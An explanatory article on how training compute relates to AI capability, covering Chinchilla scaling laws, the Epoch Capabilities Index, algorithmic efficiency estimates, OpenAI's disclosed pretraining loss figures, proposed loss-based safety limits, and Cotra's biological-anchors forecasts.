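The third analysis contained an error. Its formula put the best model for Gopher's budget at about 40 billion parameters, or about 60 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the other two analyses. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues read the data points off one of the paper's charts, fitted the formula again, and got E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. At Chinchilla's budget, these constants give about 18 tokens per parameter, in line with the usual rule. They also noted that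 error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's co-authors then confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early.

### A worked example

With 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120).

For a budget of 5e26 FLOP, N is about 2.0e12 and D is 20 times that. The best model has about 2 trillion parameters and trains on about 41 trillion tokens. For a tenth of the budget, both numbers are smaller by a factor of √10, at about 650 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Putting these values into the loss formula gives:

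| Constants | Reducible loss at 5e25 FLOP | Reducible loss at 5e26 FLOP | Reduction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.127 | 0.090 | 29% | 1.817 to 1.780 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.047 | 34% | 1.888 to 1.864 |

Increasing compute tenfold removes roughly 30% of the reducible loss with the original constants, and a little more with the corrected ones. Halving the reducible loss would take about 100 times the compute with the original constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones.

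A tenfold increase in training compute lowers the total loss by only 1% or 2%, but loss is an average per token, so the differences add up over a text. With the original constants, the larger model gives each correct token a probability about 3.7% higher on average, which makes a 1,000-token passage about 1e16 times more probable.

This example illustrates the formula and does not describe any real frontier model. A budget of 5e26 FLOP is more than 100,000 times the largest of the nine budgets in Hoffmann's second analysis, so the calculation is a very long extrapolation. The constants also apply only to DeepMind's text, method of splitting text into tokens, and model design. Developers seldom publish the losses of their leading models, but OpenAI recently showed how its pretraining loss has improved over time, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

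Developers also depart from the 20-token rule on purpose, because it doesn't account for what the model costs to run. Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B on 9,000 tokens per parameter. Under the rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 85 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, that would lower the reducible loss from 0.24 to 0.15, but generating each token of a reply would take 21 times as much arithmetic. For a company with millions of users, the smaller model can easily be the better choice.

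### From loss to benchmark scores

Users want correct answers and working code, which the loss measures only indirectly. Many word choices in ordinary text, such as "big" or "large", are a matter of taste, while a single wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Small improvements can also sharply raise success on long tasks. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time completes the whole task correctly 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time.

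Scores on multiple-choice tests can follow training compute less closely than the probabilities they are calculated from. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) took five families of open models, none above 13 billion parameters, and measured how closely each model's result on each question followed its training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed choices added up to one, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

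Test scores are hard to predict from loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%. A larger model might give them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. To forecast a test score, a researcher has to predict how the probabilities of specific wrong answers will change, which scaling laws for loss don't cover. Forecasting errors partly cancel when researchers average over many questions and tests.

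### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks in one score. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. The software estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from enough other models link those benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks.

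The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Developers can inflate their models' scores by tuning them for popular benchmarks, and a model specialised in one field can score low despite being excellent at it. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, makes the more basic objection that no single ranking can be right for both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models do the opposite.

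On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed the ECI's method to a Bayesian model. Previously, Epoch AI estimated uncertainty by refitting the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. A Bayesian model starts with a plausible range for each unknown quantity and narrows it as results come in. It produces a probability for every possible score, and can also give the chance that one AI model is better than another. The scores below come from the old method and shouldn't be mixed with newer ones.

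Epoch AI's September 2026 scores can be compared with the compute estimates in another of its tables. The ratios below for the Llama models are based on the parameter and token counts Meta published. The DeepSeek figures are also based on disclosed numbers, but the others are outside estimates.

| Comparison | Ratio of training compute | ECI | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B | 10 | 98.4 to 113.6 | +15.2 |
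| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B | about 50 | 115.4 to 129.0 | +13.6 |
| Grok-2 to Grok 3 | about 12 | 130.8 to 139.1 | +8.3 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 18 | 126.2 to 137.6 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 1.06 | 133.1 to 139.7 | +6.6 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | about 0.17 | 137.6 to 150.0 | +12.4 |

The Llama pairs are the cleanest evidence that compute raises capability, because Meta trained the models in each generation on much the same text with much the same methods. For each tenfold increase in compute, scores rose by about 15 points in the weaker Llama 2 family and about eight in Llama 3.1. They rose by eight or nine points in the Grok and GPT-4 pairs, but xAI and OpenAI also improved their methods between releases, so compute alone probably accounts for less than that. Individual scores have margins of error of several points.

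Compute accounts for almost none of the change in the last two rows. DeepSeek built R1 by giving V3 more post-training, which added about 6% to the total training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds eight points, getting the same improvement from pretraining would have taken six or seven times as much of it.

Comparisons between developers can be even more lopsided. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 137.1, almost the same as GPT-4.5, with less than a hundredth of the estimated compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 but still didn't clearly beat the best models from rival companies.

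### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch AI's table of scores lists GPT-4.5 at 3.8e26 FLOP (graded Likely) and GPT-5 at 6.6e25 FLOP (graded Speculative). If these estimates are right, GPT-5 used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

These estimates are weak. Epoch AI has also published two lower figures for GPT-4.5, and the lowest, 6.4e25, would make the two models about equal. Even with 3.8e26, the grades allow for errors of a factor of 10 in one estimate and 31 in the other. If those errors are independent and follow a bell curve in the logarithm of compute, there is only about a 75% chance that GPT-5 used less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it "very likely" that GPT-4.5 used more. That extra confidence must come from what outsiders know about OpenAI's situation at the time.

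Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue this pattern. But many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. According to Epoch AI, most language models used to receive about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for reasoning models made tripling the post-training at least as useful as tripling the pretraining. Epoch AI estimates these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older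 post-training is no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind. Epoch AI bases the factor of ten on limited data and says it varies between benchmarks.

Applying the new post-training methods to GPT-4.5 would presumably have given an even better model. Epoch AI's explanation for why OpenAI didn't is that post-training takes many experiments and good practice problems, and that experiments cost more on a larger model because the model has to produce all the answers it learns from. OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and some people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this was the deciding factor, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

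The comparison above covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. If a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training text, a broad definition of training compute would include the compute used to generate it, which would narrow the gap between the two models' training compute.

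### How reinforcement learning and longer answers help

Reasoning training makes the tokens in a model's successful attempts at a problem more probable. Over many problems, the model learns to work in steps, check results and try a different approach when one fails. It already has most of the knowledge it needs from pretraining, which is probably why a fairly small amount of extra compute can improve it so much.

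The model then has to write out its reasoning every time somebody uses it. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the first token of an answer. If it writes down intermediate results first, later tokens can build on them. At 2N FLOP per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 1e14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 4e15 FLOP, or 40 times as much. That is negligible next to a training run of 1e25 FLOP, but a billion such answers would add up to 4e24.

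A single model can score differently at different effort settings, even though its training compute is the same. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 43 on Artificial Analysis' own index of benchmarks at the lowest effort setting, 52 at medium and 57 at the maximum.

A developer can also have the model answer several times and pick the best attempt. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being correct, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will be. This helps most when a program can recognise a correct answer. Without such a check, the developer can take the most common answer, but that fails if the model usually makes the same mistake.

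Capabilities have risen faster since reasoning training arrived. In Epoch AI's analysis, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about six points a year among models without reasoning training and 14 points a year among models with it. Meanwhile, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

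Epoch AI can't say which change caused the acceleration, because reinforcement learning, longer answers and greater use of compute when answering all arrived within a few months. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can easily check the answers. The fourth measure is a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. Progress on work that is harder to check may well have been slower.

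### Did GPT-6 reverse the drop?

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would use much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing fast enough to soon raise the total, and that OpenAI was adding a lot of hardware. It warned that the prediction could be wrong if good text or practice problems ran short.

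OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't say how large. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling the training the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, who heads Nvidia, says they were Grace Blackwell GPUs.

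Nvidia rates such a chip at about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 20% to 30% utilization, 100,000 of them would pass the estimate for GPT-5 in 10 to 15 days and the higher estimate for GPT-4.5 in about 60 to 90 days. The first half of the prediction is almost certainly right. The second half is probably right too, since the largest runs now tend to last for months. However, reinforcement learning often leaves chips idle, and the cluster may not have worked on Astra at full size throughout. OpenAI hasn't published the length of the run, and Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of parameters either, so outsiders can't complete the two standard calculations.

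## How much do better algorithms change what compute buys?

Training compute shows how much arithmetic a developer used, but not how well the developer used it. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, through better network designs, better rules for adjusting the parameters, cleaner text, or a better balance between model size and data. People usually call all of these "algorithms". Algorithmic efficiency measures their combined effect as the fall in compute needed for a fixed result:

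efficiency gain = FLOP needed with the old methods / FLOP needed with the new methods

If training to a given loss took 1e24 FLOP in one year and 1.1e23 two years later, algorithmic efficiency rose ninefold, or 3x a year. A run's effective compute is the number of FLOP it would have needed to reach the same loss with the methods of some reference date. It is calculated by multiplying the run's physical compute by the efficiency gain since that date.

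Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. If the largest runs use 5x more compute each year and efficiency improves 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year and doubles about every three months. After three years, physical compute is 125 times larger, efficiency is 27 times better, and effective compute is 3,375 times larger. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 41% of that growth.

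In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. That is more than 5x a year, but not all of it counts as algorithmic efficiency in the sense used here. Some contestants rewrote the low-level programs that run on the chips, which can raise utilization and shorten training without reducing the FLOP used.

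Improvements found at this tiny scale sometimes work on large models too. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that has since been used to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The figure of 3x a year matches the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. They gathered more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens become more effective over time. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. That is equivalent to 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x. The estimate covers a period before reasoning models existed.

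*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and other colleagues published in December 2025, uses benchmark scores instead of loss. It places models on a common scale of capability, as the ECI does, and estimates that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale fell by a factor of about 6 each year, though the uncertainty interval is very wide.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got a far higher number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimated that once somebody has reached a level of capability, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

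| Estimate | Result held fixed | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on two collections of text | about 2.8x (1.8x to 5.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Place on a common capability scale | about 6x (very wide interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | A capability level that others had already reached | 16x to 60x |

These numbers could all be roughly right, because catching up is easier than leading. A follower can distil a leader's model, train on its output, copy published methods, or tune a small model for the benchmarks in question. Little of this helps the leader advance. So it would be a mistake to multiply 5x growth in frontier compute by 60x and conclude that the frontier's effective compute grows 300x a year.

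The choice of models to compare matters a great deal too, as some pairs from the previous section show. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth of the estimated compute of GPT-4 and came out 21 months later, which implies a gain of 2.9x a year. But V3 also scored 6.9 points higher on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth eight points, GPT-4's methods would have needed about 46 times V3's compute to get the same score, and the gain becomes 9x a year. (GPT-4's total is an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 31, so neither result is at all firm.)

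Meta's models avoid that problem because Meta disclosed the inputs. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B came out a year apart and used nearly the same training compute, about 8e23 and 7e23 FLOP. The newer model scored only 1.8 points higher, which suggests a gain of 1.5x to 2x. But Meta trained it on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama 2 70B. A model trained this way takes less compute to run but uses training compute inefficiently. Under the corrected scaling law, a well-proportioned model would perform as well with a fifth of the training compute. Adjusting for this raises the gain to roughly 10x, though the true figure could be much higher or lower because of the margins of error on the two scores.

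### Gains that grow with scale

A single yearly multiplier makes sense only if new methods save the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which Gundlach's team put at a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find the innovations responsible.

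First they trained small models with and without each of the main innovations of the period. Together these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10x. Published results for other innovations added less than another 10x, so the total was under 100x, far short of 22,000x. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, at several levels of compute. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute rose, so its advantage kept growing. By extrapolating that advantage to larger runs, they could account for a gain of 6,930x, most of it from the switch to transformers.

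The reason a steeper line matters so much is simple algebra. Suppose that the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one. Dividing the compute that the old method needs by the compute C that the new one needs for the same loss gives

efficiency gain = constant × C^(b/a − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if a and b are equal, and grows with compute if b is larger. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 1e20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 1e25. Exponents that differ by only 11% would produce this change.

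With such a method, a developer whose compute grows 5x a year would gain about 20% in efficiency each year without any new ideas. The two trends multiplied to get the 15x figure are then not independent, so if the growth of physical compute slows, some of the efficiency gain slows too. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that progress for small models has been much slower than people had assumed, since the big savings appear only in big runs.

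Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on small models, so their estimate of the transformer's advantage in a frontier run is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude. The switch from LSTMs to transformers also happened only once, and the benefits of many of the other innovations they tested depended little on scale. One multiplier may therefore still be a fair approximation for the years since that switch.

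Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, raises a different objection, about measurement. He wants to know whether AI systems could speed up AI progress by improving algorithms alone, without extra hardware. He accepts that scale-dependent gains count against this, because they stop growing without more compute. But he thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. At 5x a year, compute grows by only half in three months, and in his illustration that raises the saving from an existing method by less than 5%. The 2024 study's comparison spans eleven years, so it mixes the gains from new algorithms with the gains from greater scale far more. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

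### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss is one useful kind of data, because two models with the same loss on the same text have had roughly the same effective compute in pretraining, whether their developers used more chips or better methods. But developers have historically treated the losses of their leading models as trade secrets.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tested the base models, after pretraining and before post-training, on the same held-out data, which was code from its own codebase that had been kept out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the log of perplexity, which is the same as loss. Perplexity is therefore e^loss, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely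 tokens.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| MAI-2 Base, from Microsoft | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| Model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The Microsoft figure comes from the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test data, and its model splits text into the same tokens, so the numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman says MAI-2 is close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

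Two days later, METR fitted a bent line to OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

It is tempting to convert these losses into effective compute, but the result depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on this code, which nobody knows. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 can serve as an example. If the reducible loss shrinks with compute at the same rate as in the corrected scaling law, the fall is worth this much:

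| Assumed lowest possible loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5x |
| 0.5 | 13x |
| 0.6 | 41x |

Growth of 15x a year would have come to about 13,000x over the roughly three and a half years between those two models. The table is only a rough guide, because the scaling law describes DeepMind's text, not OpenAI's code. Still, the gap is so large that OpenAI's base models probably didn't follow the 15x trend for most of that time.

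### Why did the loss fall faster?

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI, in a footnote to Pachocki's post, attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. According to the article, AI systems did contribute meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

More compute must explain part of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and the chips were faster than before. Better algorithms very likely contributed too, but OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4 or its successors, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The years when loss stayed flat are ambiguous for the same reason. A later model that matched GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute would be a tenfold gain in efficiency but would show no progress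 on a chart of loss.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that the bend mostly shows pretraining recovering after a stall. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud in similar terms. gw argues that OpenAI still had unused chips after Spud and could follow it with larger runs in quick succession. Outsiders usually expect a very large run to take three or four months, so another could fit in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

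The figures fit this account well. A fall of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 comes to about 0.08, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone is that large. As Mowshowitz points out, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same, so in February 2025 OpenAI had already reached the level of one of its 2026 models, with a model it then chose not to build on.

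The stall also had a practical cause. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them, when the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

Comparing the recent pace with a period of stalled progress exaggerates the change. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average. The pace since February is two to three times that, which is still a large acceleration but much smaller than sevenfold.

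Recovery also overlaps with the compute and algorithms explanations, since OpenAI had to recover through one or the other. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog of ideas and unused chips, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. It should keep falling steeply through 2027 if OpenAI's research has become permanently faster. Ten months of data isn't enough to tell which is happening.

Part of the bend could come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new method divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so an unchanged model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise would offset more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The change would make the flat stretch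 look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain a steep fall in 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. If newer models trained on more code resembling OpenAI's, their loss on this test would also fall faster than their loss on general text. A Microsoft model reached a similar level, which is modest evidence that the low scores are not peculiar to OpenAI's own training.

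### How much of the gain comes from AI research by AI?

Automation matters because it could make the acceleration self-reinforcing. Earlier in November, METR had published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* summarizes METR as concluding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

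The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has had one such speed-up. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, in which case there is less need to credit its AI researchers for the speed-up.

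The speedrun suggests that AI systems were still weak at this kind of research not long ago. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly tuned record. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. METR estimates that a person needs about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. The models' help was real but modest, and newer models may well do better.

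OpenAI's ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, while the loss of its base models was flat. The loss began falling faster only in 2026. Pretraining loss and benchmark scores can evidently move separately for years, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use loss to regulate capability.

### Pachocki's proposal for limits

Pachocki proposes something similar. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. He wants an industry standard that sets the first limit and what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually a framework for further limits. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He named no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity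 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

He argues that new capabilities tend to appear as loss falls, and that nobody can predict which ones will appear at which loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks deep learning research could see a similar jump as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz doubts that the OpenAI example shows cause and effect, because many things about the models were improving at the same time.

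The rate of progress determines how urgent the proposal is. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take around three years.

A limit on loss is attractive because it accounts for algorithmic progress, which a ceiling on physical compute leaves out. If regulators froze the size of training runs and efficiency still improved 3x a year, developers could do 27 times as much with the same FLOP after three years. Under the corrected scaling law, that would cut the reducible loss by 44% without exceeding the ceiling. Algorithmic progress also weakens the legal compute thresholds a little every year. A limit on loss would apply however a developer reached it, including through ideas from its own AI systems.

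Mint's *Explained* sets out serious weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their numbers aren't comparable. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides a model's total loss over a passage by the passage's length in bytes instead of tokens. That removes the effect of tokenization but not of the choice of text. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Near it, progress will seem to slow, although each small improvement may correspond to a larger gain in ability, so a limit placed slightly too low could be badly wrong.

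Loss also doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS cites researchers at Google DeepMind who say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. As with the multiple-choice tests in the previous section, a model can give the right answer a higher probability than before and still rank a wrong one first.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he welcomes the disclosure and says he is eager to work on shared measures. The two curves show how fast each company is improving, but they can't show which is ahead unless both companies test their models on the same text.

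Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is more cautious about basing a limit on it, and says a complete system for pacing AI development would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss. He stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stop pretraining just short of a limit and put all its remaining effort into reinforcement learning.

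The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5, released a few months before GPT-5.2, scored almost 24 points higher on the ECI than GPT-4. A limit on pretraining loss set slightly below GPT-4's would have allowed nearly all of that improvement, including the arrival of reasoning models.

A ceiling on total training compute would at least count the FLOP used for reinforcement learning, though it would not capture improvements in how effective that training is. Neither measure covers the reasoning a model does when it answers or the tools a company connects to it. Both are also weak indicators of how dangerous a model is, because safety training can change what a model will do without changing either number much.

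Loss also lacks the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler cite in defending compute thresholds. Before a run, a developer can only forecast loss, and checking it requires access to the base model and to test data that the developer hasn't trained on. Test data will end up in training sets unless it is kept secret, and then developers have to trust whoever keeps it. A workable rule would probably use planned compute to decide which runs need watching, loss during pretraining to catch unexpected gains in efficiency, and direct tests of capability after each stage of post-training.

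## How do forecasters use training compute?

Forecasters mostly use training compute to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing a month of programming work unaided or running AI research without people. They project how much compute the largest training runs will use, adjust for better algorithms, decide how much compute the ability requires, and find the year in which the projection reaches that requirement. Every step needs an assumption:

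| Step | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | Extend the growth of the largest runs | Money, chips and electricity keep up |
| Efficiency | Multiply by the expected gain from better algorithms | The gains continue even if compute grows more slowly |
| Capability | Set the effective compute that the ability requires | Past results still hold at scales nobody has tried |
| Date | Find when the projection reaches the requirement | Somebody builds the model once it is affordable |

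If both growth rates stay constant, the wait is

years = log(R / C) / log(g × a)

where R is the effective compute required, C is the effective compute of the largest run today, g is the yearly growth factor of physical compute, and a is the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency. Because R sits inside a logarithm, a large error in it can have a modest effect on the date. If effective compute grows 15x a year, setting R ten times too high delays the forecast by only ten months. If it grows 2.5x a year, the same mistake adds two and a half years.

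### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a system, so she had no direct evidence of how much compute it would take and turned to biology for comparisons.

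In her 2020 report "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra roughly estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s. A person lives through about a billion seconds by their early thirties, so growing into a capable adult takes about 1e24 FLOP. At the other extreme, she estimated that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors together performed about 1e41 FLOP over the course of evolution.

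Her other anchors lie between these two and assume neural networks trained with the methods of 2020. Three of them use a network that does about as much arithmetic per second as a brain, or somewhat more. They differ in how long the network has to act before it finds out how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets its answer immediately, while one learning to run a company might wait months. For these anchors,

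training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

so making each example 1,000 times longer makes the training compute 1,000 times larger. The last anchor gives the network as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and makes each example as long as a human generation.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning, about 1e24 FLOP before adjustment | 5% |
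| Short horizon | Examples lasting seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Examples lasting minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples lasting weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All our ancestors' nervous systems, about 1e41 FLOP | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. She also spread each anchor over several orders of magnitude. She shifted the lifetime anchor upwards because current algorithms learn less efficiently than people do. Combining the anchors gave a probability distribution over the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms.

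Cotra converted these compute requirements into dates by estimating when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. A dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected that amount to double every two and a half years. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and this spending to then double every two years, up to 1% of US economic output. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

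In 2022 she moved her median estimate for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030. She had come to think that a model able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that a model could learn much of that work from short examples. She therefore gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute. She also expected early successes to attract more money and researchers.

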